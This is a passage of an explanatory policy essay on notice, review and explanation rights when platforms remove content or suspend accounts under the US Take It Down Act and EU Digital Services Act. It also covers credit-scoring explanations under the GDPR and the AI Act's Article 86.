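| Duty to tell the uploader | Yes | No |
| Counter-notice | Yes | No |
| Liability for a knowingly false complaint | Losses and legal fees | None in the Act |
| What a platform risks by ignoring a valid complaint | Its protection from damages | Up to $53,088 per violation |

The victims' case for speed is that people can copy an intimate image within hours, and a ruling two weeks later will not make them delete their copies. The problem is also widespread. In a letter to Meta that Senator Wyden's office (2026) published in November, senators cite a survey in which 6% of young people said someone had targeted them with AI-generated intimate images. They also cite a finding by UNESCO and UN Women that 45% of the women journalists surveyed had censored themselves because of online violence,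 a category that includes much more than images. If intimate images have a similar effect, quick removal protects speech as well as privacy.

The free-expression objection is that the Act lets platforms remove lawful material at little legal risk. A platform faces a penalty if it ignores a valid request, but no liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins therefore advises platforms to err on the side of removal unless the content is clearly lawful. Requests are also difficult to check, because an image rarely shows whether the person in it agreed to its publication. An adult performer's rival or angry former business partner could send a false request, and the performer might never learn why the image was removed.

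The Act's criminal part exempts images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but its removal duty does not. A politician could therefore demand the removal of a newsworthy image even if publishing it was not a crime. Experience with YouTube's copyright form suggests that some people will try this. At least 6% of requests made through the form appear to be false, even though copyright law penalises knowing misrepresentation.

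### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Apple, TikTok and X, to remind them of the duty, according to FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026). On 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcement and opened a website for complaints about platforms. The same month, it warned 12 companies that they appeared to have no removal procedure. These companies offer "nudify" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes.

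In September the FTC was still asking people to report platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a penalty against any platform yet. Platforms therefore have little guidance on how far they may question a doubtful request before the deadline.

Prosecutors have been quicker to use the Act's criminal provisions. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that a court sentenced James Strahler to 15 years for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence. The Act's maximum is three years for each offence of publishing an image, so the sentence cannot rest on one such offence. A defendant like Strahler gets a judge, a lawyer and a chance to contest the evidence. Losing a post is far less serious than going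 to prison, but the Act gives an uploader none of these protections when a platform removes an image.

### When removal can come first

Whether to remove first depends on how likely the complaint is to be right and on which mistake does more harm. Let *p* be the chance that the complaint is right, *H* the harm of leaving unlawful material online until someone decides, and *h* the harm of keeping lawful material offline for the same time. Removing first does less harm on average if

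*pH* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or equivalently *p* > *h* / (*H* + *h*)

If leaving a real intimate image online is ten times as harmful as wrongly removing a lawful one, removal is the better choice whenever the complaint is more than about 9% likely to be valid. The ratio is a matter of judgement, but most genuine-looking requests would meet that threshold. If the two harms are equal, removal is better only when the complaint is more likely valid than not.

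Copyright complaints vary much more. A complete copy of an unreleased film is easy to recognise and can do great damage within a day. A few seconds of music in a campaign video cost the owner little, and a court can compensate the owner later, but a candidate whose video is taken down before an election can't recover the lost time. Where the loss is only money, YouTube can use Content ID to take a milder step than removal, leaving the video up and holding the disputed advertising revenue until it can pay whoever wins.

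The calculation justifies removal only until someone has heard the uploader's side. The longer a lawful image stays offline, the greater the harm, and under the Take It Down Act it may never come back. The case for speed supports the 48-hour deadline, but not the lack of notice or review afterwards. Uploaders in the EU can expect both under the Digital Services Act.

Copying section 512's counter-notice would work poorly because a victim would have about two weeks to sue or see the image return. A platform could instead tell the uploader about the removal without identifying who complained, and have a reviewer consider any evidence of consent while the image stays offline. The FTC (2026) already suggests that platforms number each request and send victims updates, so a message to the uploader would add little work.

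## Removed posts and suspended accounts under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives uploaders the notice and review that the Take It Down Act leaves out. When a platform removes a post or suspends an account, it must explain why, reconsider the decision free of charge if the user complains, and cooperate with an outside dispute body if the user is still dissatisfied. The DSA has applied to most platforms in the EU since February 2024, according to the European Commission's *Two years of the Digital Services Act ensuring safer online spaces* (2026). The outside review often fails because the platform does not send the evidence it holds.

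### From a statement of reasons to a court

The Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), offers a user four steps:

| Step | Who decides | Which services it covers | Time limit | Binding on the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | The service | All hosting services | Due by the time the restriction starts | Does not apply |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform, but not by software alone | Online platforms, except small firms | The user has at least six months to complain | Yes |
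| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | A certified body that the user chooses | Online platforms, except small firms | 90 days, or up to 180 in highly complex cases | No |
| Court | A judge | All services | The user can sue at any stage | Yes |

A hosting service is any business that stores material for its users, such as a web host or a cloud-storage company. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads the material to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. The exemption for small firms covers those with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, unless they run a very large platform. A small forum that bans someone must therefore give them reasons, but only a court has to hear their complaint.

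Under Article 17, a service must give reasons when it removes a post, makes it harder to find, withholds advertising income or suspends an account. It must state the facts it relied on, the law or contract term it applied and why the material broke that rule. It must also disclose any use of software to find the material or make the decision, and tell the user how to challenge the outcome. It may name the person who complained only where this is strictly necessary, so a victim who reports an intimate image can usually stay anonymous.

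The duty to give reasons does not cover "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or spam. This makes sense for real spammers, who would use the explanation to improve their next attempt. But if software mistakes an ordinary user for a spammer, the error may leave them with their posts removed and no explanation.

Unlike *Goldberg*, the Act generally lets platforms remove posts or suspend accounts before users can contest the decision. The main exception is Article 23, under which a platform must warn users who frequently post "manifestly illegal" material before it suspends them. It must then consider how many illegal items they posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious the items were and, if possible, what the users intended. But in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms, according to the European Commission's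 *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The duty to warn, as worded, therefore probably does not cover most suspensions.

Article 23 also applies to complainants. If someone frequently sends manifestly unfounded reports, the platform must warn them and then stop processing their reports for a time. This deterrent is far easier to use than the American lawsuit for misrepresentation, because the wrongly accused user does not have to prove what the complainant knew.

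### 165 million complaints

In the Act's first two years, users contested 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems. The platforms reversed about 30% of them, or almost 50 million, as the European Commission reported in February 2026.

Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints. It doesn't require a person to look at each post, and it sets no minimum review time, so a platform could probably comply with much less than full human review. But the platforms could afford to have a person review every complaint properly. At five minutes per complaint, all the platforms together would have needed about 2,400 reviewers working eight hours a day, every day of the two years.

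As with welfare appeals, the 30% overturn rate does not show what share of all restrictions were wrong, because users who complain are not a random sample of those whose posts or accounts a platform has restricted.

Platforms also judge these complaints themselves. They may reverse some correct decisions to avoid an argument and confirm some wrong ones. Still, platforms withdrew a measure almost 50 million times after somebody objected, which would be hard to explain if their first decisions were nearly always right.

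Users must be able to find the complaint system and understand the accusation. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports targets of online abuse, tested reporting, internal complaints and dispute settlement on very large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and found serious deficiencies. GFF, a German civil-rights organisation, alleges in a complaint to Ireland's media regulator that YouTube systematically fails to give adequate reasons. Meta has promised to make reporting and complaints on Facebook and Instagram easily accessible, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

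### Appeals Centre Europe

The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes, but they are independent of the platforms and several publish their results. At one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, a user fills in a form and staff check whether the Centre covers the dispute. They then ask the platform for the post or, if it has suspended an account, for the last post that broke its rules. Once they have it, they decide whether the platform applied its own policies correctly, taking human rights into account.

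The Centre does not take disputes about copyright, impersonation, hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a YouTube uploader disputing a copyright claim like those described earlier would have to use another body. It also does not decide whether content is illegal. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September to hear disputes about illegal content, including suspensions for posting it.

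Between April 2025 and March 2026 the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made over 10,200 decisions, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them the platform had not sent the content, and the Centre found for the user by default. It saw the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. The results varied greatly with the type of dispute:

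| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Default decisions | Decisions after seeing the content | Share of those overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | About 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed content | About 2,000 | About 1,200 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up content that someone had reported | Nearly 5,000 | About 1,100 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

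The figure of 5,000 defaults on suspensions is what remains of the total after subtracting the other two groups.

About three quarters of the cases behind the 59% came from people who wanted a platform to remove something. When users challenged removals or suspensions that affected them, the Centre overturned roughly 350 of 720 decisions, or 49%. That is still a high rate for an outside review.

Some of these users got a remedy. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user's account for hate speech, but the Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok followed its decision. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although it was blurred as Meta's rules require. Meta restored it in March 2026. The Centre also agreed with platforms when the evidence supported them, as in the case of a Dutch user whose post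 praised throwing a brick into someone's home.

Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, much longer than the deadline for a site to restore material after an American counter-notice. Article 21 does not require a platform to restore a post or account while the dispute is open, so someone who earns a living from their account may lose two months' income even if they win. The Centre has since cut the average by two weeks, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

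### When the platform keeps the evidence

If a platform refuses to send the disputed content, the Centre can still view a post that is online by following its link, but not a removed post or a closed account. The Centre therefore decided fewer than 3% of eligible suspension disputes on the content. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those, so about one eligible suspension dispute in a hundred ended with a reasoned decision in the user's favour. Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases from Facebook and Instagram.

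Suspensions affect individuals most. Hughes (2026) reports in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that two-thirds of individuals' eligible disputes were about suspensions. Hughes runs the Centre, which has an interest in attracting more disputes, but a suspension is a heavier measure than a removal because it can cut a person off from friends, old photographs and customers at once.

Platforms may have a fair excuse in some of these cases, because most of the suspended users were accused of breaking rules about accounts rather than about particular posts. A platform might, for example, suspend someone because dozens of accounts have signed in from the same phone. A reviewer who asks for the last offending post would find there isn't one, and would need sign-in records instead.

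Other explanations are weaker. According to Appeals Centre Europe, platforms have said they could not locate the content even when the user had supplied all the details the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Sometimes they sent only the short biography from the user's profile. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms find it hard to trace their own moderation decisions from start to finish. Citron's proposed audit trail would help here. Article 17 already requires a platform to state the facts behind a suspension, which seems hard to do properly if the platform cannot find those facts a few weeks later.

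Missing evidence also makes the 35% hard to interpret. Users choose which suspensions to contest, and platforms then decide which of those the Centre can examine. If platforms mostly send cases in which the violation is obvious, they probably make more mistakes in the cases they don't send. The Centre overturned 25 of 56 Facebook suspensions and 14 of 56 TikTok suspensions, but the difference may reflect which files each company sent.

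YouTube gave a different reason for not sending content, saying the Centre "has not put in place the privacy safeguards necessary" for the company to share user data, Columbia Gorge News reported. The Centre received nothing from YouTube in its first ten months and could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). YouTube strongly disputed the Centre's findings because the Centre had not reviewed all the content.

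The privacy objection is reasonable in principle, because a removed video may show people other than the uploader, and the uploader cannot consent for them. But secure access and a limit on how long the reviewer may keep the material would address much of this concern. YouTube and the Centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first items, but progress has since been very slow. Appeals Centre Europe reports that it asked YouTube's owner, Google, for more than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026, and that it received only two of the items it needed because they were no longer public. With an agreement in place, a lack of safeguards no longer seems an adequate explanation for the delay. YouTube also maintains that comments fall outside the Act, so a user whose comment it removes may not even reach the stage where the Centre requests the content.

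### Why a default win may restore nothing

If a platform does not send the content within 30 days, the Centre can decide for the user by default. In principle, it is sensible to put the burden of proof on the platform, because it made the accusation and has the records. Robodebt did the opposite and treated a recipient's silence as proof of a debt.

However, the Centre cannot reopen an account, while the Australian government could collect its debts. The Centre's decisions do not bind platforms, which only have to engage with it "in good faith". A default decision is especially easy to ignore because, unlike a reasoned one, it contains no finding about what the user did and no outsider's reasons for thinking the platform misread its own policy. The user has formally won but may still have no account and has no independent findings to take to court.

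A platform can thus avoid an unwelcome finding by withholding the evidence. It will almost certainly lose if it doesn't send the content, but that loss may have little practical effect, whereas sending the content creates a substantial chance of a reasoned decision against it.

Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to cooperate, but it could do considerable harm. If the 35% overturn rate held for the 5,000 suspension cases the Centre could not examine, automatic restoration would bring back about 1,750 accounts that should be open and 3,250 that a reviewer would have kept closed, including some run by scammers. A financial penalty for withholding evidence would be safer, because it would encourage platforms to send the file but would not decide the case. The dispute bodies can't impose one, since Article 21 limits their fees to their costs, so regulators would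 have to treat repeated refusals as a breach of the duty of good faith.

The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, done externally for the European Commission and published in November 2026, found that the system works but that its effectiveness depends partly on good-faith cooperation. The exchange of case information and the implementation of decisions were two of the five problem areas it examined. The study does not assess whether any platform broke the law, although the Commission plans to use the findings in its supervision of very large platforms. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are negotiating recommendations on best practice.

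Hughes argues that non-binding decisions are still useful because they make platforms reconsider and, together, reveal recurring mistakes. For example, the Centre overturned 65 of the 100 removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods. A platform seeking a systemic remedy could use that result to recheck similar removals. In the Robodebt case, by contrast, the tribunal's early rulings were not public. But 100 cases can serve only as a warning, and the Centre cannot find such patterns if a platform withholds most of its files.

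### Other dispute bodies

By September 2026 there were eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies, all free for users, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). The most detailed comparison comes from Eder and colleagues, two of whom work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin.

User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the proceedings it concluded in 2025. The Centre's 59% excludes defaults, and with those included, 88% of its decisions went against the platform. The better comparison with the 59% is User Rights' rate of 72.1% in cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. User Rights also had trouble getting evidence. Where it expected a platform to supply restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions with information missing, and almost all of those favoured the user.

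Other bodies had similar difficulties. In Austria, a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of admissible cases. CEAH, another certified body, complained of brief and standardised replies. Hungary's body turned away people whose accounts were hacked and then suspended, because it could not identify a separate platform decision to review. Those users may have done nothing wrong. Appeals Centre Europe also excludes hacked accounts.

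User Rights also tracks what platforms do after its decisions, which matters more to users than the overturn rate. Users got what they had asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta's platforms. The mix of cases may explain part of this gap, but hardly all of it. Another measure also counts cases where User Rights agreed with the platform. By that measure, the content ended up as User Rights recommended almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Appeals Centre Europe's experience with Meta was somewhat better at first. RTÉ reported that by August 2025 Meta had implemented around half of the Centre's decisions, excluding cases where Meta did not reply.

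Some disputes end without a ruling because the platform reverses its decision. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start and invites it to do this. Platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was above half at one platform and about 2% at another. At CEAH, platforms reversed their decisions in 16 of 165 cases. Users then do not have to wait for evidence, and the Centre now offers this option as well. The reversals also suggest that many of these mistakes were easy to see once someone looked, and that internal review could have caught them. Some of these users may have skipped that review, because the Act allows them to go straight to an outside body.

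The fees that out-of-court dispute settlement bodies earn could affect their decisions. Platforms bear the costs whether they win or lose, and Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards quantity over quality. The bodies may also favour users, who choose which body hears their case and might prefer one with a high overturn rate. The Act requires bodies to be independent and forbids linking their members' pay to outcomes, but a body that attracts more cases can still collect more fees. The best check would be for two bodies to review the same random sample of posts without knowing each other's answers. If they often disagreed, a high overturn rate would reflect who reviewed the posts as much as how well the platform had moderated them.

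The European Commission reports a lower overturn rate for outside bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of closed cases.

### Disputes about posts that stay up

The Centre's overturn rate rose from 59% to 74% in its next report, which covers October 2025 to September 2026 and shares six months with the previous one. The Centre received 43,000 disputes in that period. Part of the rise probably comes from disputes about scams, which the Centre had recently begun to accept, so we can't conclude from it that platforms had become much worse at judging their users. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 cases in which platforms had left up suspected scams, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026).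 Scams would explain the whole rise only if they made up about 56% of the reviewed cases, assuming the rate for everything else had stayed at 59%.

Organised complainants also affect the figures. In the earlier report, nearly half of the decisions on content concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre reviewed posts in more than 1,000 disputes brought by three organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, and disagreed with the platform in 68% of them. These groups know the rules and gather examples to demonstrate a problem. Their success is good evidence that platforms miss a lot of hate speech, particularly in smaller languages such as Slovak, but it cannot show how often software removes lawful posts. Platforms are known to have followed only a handful of these decisions.

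When someone who reported a post wins an outside review, the person who wrote it loses, yet the procedure that Appeals Centre Europe describes has no step for hearing the writer. If the platform accepts the decision and removes the post, it must give the writer reasons and consider a complaint. But under Article 21, the platform may refuse a second outside review if a review body has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. On a literal reading, a writer could lose access to outside review because of a dispute they never knew about. Review bodies could avoid this by inviting the writer to respond before they recommend a removal, at least when the post is not urgent or dangerous.

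## Credit scores in Europe and the right to an explanation

In the EU, someone who fails a credit check has a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They usually have to request it, whereas a platform that removes a post has to explain why even if the user does not ask. The company that turned them down may not know the reason, because lenders and phone companies often buy credit scores, which estimate how likely a person is to pay, from a business the applicant has never dealt with. Two judgments, in 2023 and 2025, clarified how GDPR rights work when one company calculates the score and another refuses the customer.

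### What Articles 22 and 15 guarantee

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's finances, health or reliability. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

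There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health.

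Unlike *Goldberg*, Article 22 does not require a review before the decision takes effect. A lender can refuse a loan at once and have an employee look at the file weeks later. This is easier to accept than suddenly stopping a welfare payment, because most credit applicants are not about to lose their only income, but a buyer whose mortgage is approved a month late may already have lost the house.

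Applicants need to know the reasons for a refusal in order to contest it. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and about its significance and expected consequences. Companies must also provide such information unprompted around the time they collect someone's data, but they can't explain a decision they have not made. American lenders, by contrast, generally have to give reasons for a refusal.

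### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a woman a loan because of her credit score. She asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company, what data it held on her and how it had assessed her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

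If that was right, nobody had to give her a useful answer. The lender had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but said it had made no decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU closed this gap in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case, so in practice the score determined the outcome before the bank acted. The Hague District Court had reasoned similarly about SyRI's risk reports.

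As a result, a scoring company in SCHUFA's position must explain its scores, and it can produce them only under one of the three exceptions. It normally has no contract with the applicant, so it may have to rely on a national law. The Court left it to the German court to decide whether German law qualified.

The court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below a bank's usual cut-off. The score is clearly decisive if the bank refuses 980 of them, but probably not if its staff approve 400 after reading their payslips. Applicants can't see these figures, so they may not be able to prove that Article 22 applies, but a data protection authority can demand the records.

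### A refusal over €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a €10-a-month contract. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

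The company lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court found that she could not understand her score from that. The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna refused CK's request to enforce it. The city considered the company's explanation sufficient, although the company had added nothing since the ruling.

CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she needed the following:

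- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that Dun & Bradstreet had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had given her indicated very good credit, yet the phone company had received an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

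The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the law required, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after CK's first court victory. The phone contract would have cost her about €640 over that time. The judgment did not end her case, because the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court then decides the dispute (the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

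### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the automated decision process and its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the company must provide it even if the calculation is complicated.

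The words "actually applied" mean that if CK's real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet described to her, the company must explain how it reached the real one. She is also entitled to see the credit profile itself, because the ordinary right of access covers personal data that a company generates about someone.

The explanation is meant to let the person respond to the decision and contest it. A formula or a detailed account of every step in the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't do that with a page of mathematics. The judgment suggests that a company could instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is only one acceptable method, and the national court has to judge whether it is clear enough in each case.

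An invented lender shows the difference. It calculates its own scores and estimates an applicant's chance of repaying a loan as

chance of repaying = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = 2.2 + 0.1*a* + 0.2*j* − 1.5*d* − 0.3*c*

Here *a* is the number of years at the current address, *j* the number of years in the current job, *d* the number of unpaid debts and *c* the number of other credit applications in the past six months. An applicant with one year at her address, four years in her job, one unpaid debt and two other applications has a *z* of 1 and an estimated chance of 73%. The lender requires 85%. If it sent her only the formula, she would need to know what the letters meant, which values it had used for her and how to work with exponents. A more useful letter might read:

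> We refused your application for a €6,000 loan because our software estimated a 73% chance that you would repay it, and we require at least 85%. No employee took part in the decision. The software used four facts. First, you have one unpaid debt, a €140 electricity bill that a debt collector reported in May. Without it, the estimate would have been 92% and we would have approved the loan. Second, you made two other credit applications in the past six months, according to a credit register. With none, the estimate would have been 83%. Third, you have lived at your address for one year, according to the population register. With six years, the estimate would have been 82%. Fourth, you have been in your job for four years, according to your application. With six years, the estimate would have been 80%. With six years at your address and no other credit applications, the estimate would have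 been 89% and we would have approved the loan. If any of this is wrong, or if we should know something else, please reply, and an employee with the authority to approve the loan will reconsider your application. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

### Which errors the letter reveals

The applicant might recognise the electricity bill as the previous tenant's. She can prove this with her lease, and she knows from the letter that the correction would be enough to get the loan.

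Suppose the debt is hers, but the other two records are wrong. The register recorded two credit applications when she had only compared prices on a website. She has lived in the same building for six years, but moved to another flat a year ago. Correcting either record alone would leave the estimate below 85%, while correcting both would raise it to 89%. If the letter had covered only one change at a time, she might have concluded that neither mistake was worth disputing.

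A lender can't list every combination of changes, however, because four facts can change in 15 combinations and 20 facts in more than a million. Someone has to choose which combinations to include, and that choice affects which mistakes the applicant notices. It would be sensible to start with the facts from outside sources, because she has had no chance to check them.

Explaining how different inputs would have changed a decision can also reveal an unfair factor. The Vienna expert's list of CK's data included her sex. If a company had to tell a woman that it would have approved a man with the same record, she would have grounds for a discrimination complaint, even though she couldn't change that input.

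The letter would not reveal a mistake in the formula itself. Suppose the lender's research supported a weight of 0.5 for an unpaid debt, but a programmer typed 1.5. With the correct weight, the applicant's estimate would have been 88% and she would have got the loan. The letter accurately describes the calculation the software performed, so she has no reason to suspect an error. To find the mistake, the lender or an outside expert would have to compare the software with the research behind it, or its predictions with what many borrowers went on to repay.

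### Trade secrets

Scoring companies have a reasonable worry about changed-input explanations, because they can give away the formula. In the letter above, removing one debt raises the estimate from 73% to 92%. A rival who knew the general form of the equation could work out the weight of a debt:

ln(0.92 / 0.08) − ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 1.45

The true weight is 1.5, and the small error comes only from rounding the percentages. With a few such letters, the rival could reconstruct the whole formula. But the lender could leave out the percentages and state only whether each change would have led to approval. That would reveal much less to a rival, and the applicant would still learn that the lender refused her the loan because of the electricity bill.

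Under EU law, a trade secret is information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion, because the person's interest in access must be weighed against the protection of the trade secret in each case. Secrecy can limit what a person receives, but it should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

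If a company believes an explanation would disclose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the Vienna expert wanted. A judge could, for example, compare those scores with CK's in private and tell her only whether they fit the company's explanation.

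This is a sensible compromise, and it lets someone check whether the company has told the truth. But CK may have to rely on an official or an expert to spot a problem in evidence she can't see, whereas *Goldberg* gave welfare recipients a chance to confront the evidence against them. Also, if the company refuses to explain, the person has to complain before anyone examines the secret. Few people would spend years pursuing a complaint over a phone contract, so a company that wrongly claims secrecy will usually face no challenge unless regulators also check on their own initiative.

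### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is weakest when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer reads an AI system's score, weighs it against payslips and then refuses the loan, the decision is probably not "solely" automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers many of these cases, because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" an AI system's output, even if a person was involved.

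The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* requires the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the AI system and not the company that developed it, to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The person can ask for this explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

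The right covers only high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, or that select job applicants. Its entry on credit excludes software for detecting financial fraud. A bank customer might therefore get an explanation under Article 86 for the refusal of a loan but not for the closure of an account after a fraud alert, although the closure could do more damage.

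Article 86 is also a fallback. It applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right:

| How the refusal happens | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses the loan and no person is involved | Yes | Normally unnecessary, because the GDPR provides it |
| The lender draws strongly on another company's score | Yes, from the scoring company | Possibly, from the lender about its own part |
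| An employee weighs an AI score against other evidence | Probably not | Yes, from the lender |
| Fraud software blocks an account and no person is involved | Yes, unless a legal restriction applies | Not under the annex's entry on credit |

The second row is uncertain because Article 86 stops applying only "to the extent" that the other right exists. A scoring company can explain its score but not why a particular bank chose its cut-off, so there is a good case for requiring the bank to explain the cut-off.

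Article 86 does not itself give the person a right to human review or to contest the decision, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European federation of consumer groups, asks for official guidelines to fill some of these gaps. It wants deployers to explain decisions without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse an explanation. People could then take the explanation to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

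BEUC also argues that the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* should guide the interpretation of Article 86, since both laws require a "meaningful" explanation. This seems right about how clear an explanation must be. BEUC further suggests that an explanation should help people find out whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation. That is harder to support from the text, because a lender can describe the main elements of one refusal without revealing how well the system works for everyone else.

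### When Article 86 applies

Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU amended it, postponing the main duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, such as risk management and human oversight, until 2 December 2027. The Council adopted the changes on 29 June and they came into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

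Those duties are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies. Under the consolidated text, the right to an explanation therefore appears to have applied since August 2026, sixteen months before the high-risk duties start. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, so a lender could argue that no credit-scoring system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and that nobody can use Article 86 yet. The better reply is that lawmakers delayed the duties to give companies time to prepare their systems, and a lender does not need that time to explain a decision it has already made. A court may have to settle the point.

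The delay causes a practical problem even if Article 86 already applies. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist with decisions about them, but this duty is in Chapter III and so applies later. Until then, a borrower whom a loan officer turns down may have a right to ask about the AI system's role without anyone having to tell her that a system was used.

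### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. The article would state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The Commission also proposed widening the exception for contracts, so that a company could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

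The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) repeats the Commission's argument that the change would give companies greater legal certainty. This argument has some merit. An employee could, in principle, assess almost any loan application, so the exception would rarely apply if "necessary" were read very strictly. Customers who want a small loan within minutes may also prefer an automated decision.

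But the change would make it easier to justify automated decisions whenever a contract is involved, as the digital-rights network EDRi warned in *Assessment of the first draft*. A company that wanted to automate its refusals would no longer have to show why it needed to. The customer could still ask for human intervention, but only after the refusal, and many people would not know to ask.

The Council, which represents the member states, removed the change from its draft in February 2026. EDRi welcomed this but objected to another part, which would let companies reject a request for personal data if they could show that the person making it had an abusive intention. That could affect explanations too, because people ask for them through the same right of access. Someone in CK's position doesn't know which record is wrong and can only ask a broad question, so EDRi wants the law to state that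 a request is not abusive just because it is broad or exploratory.

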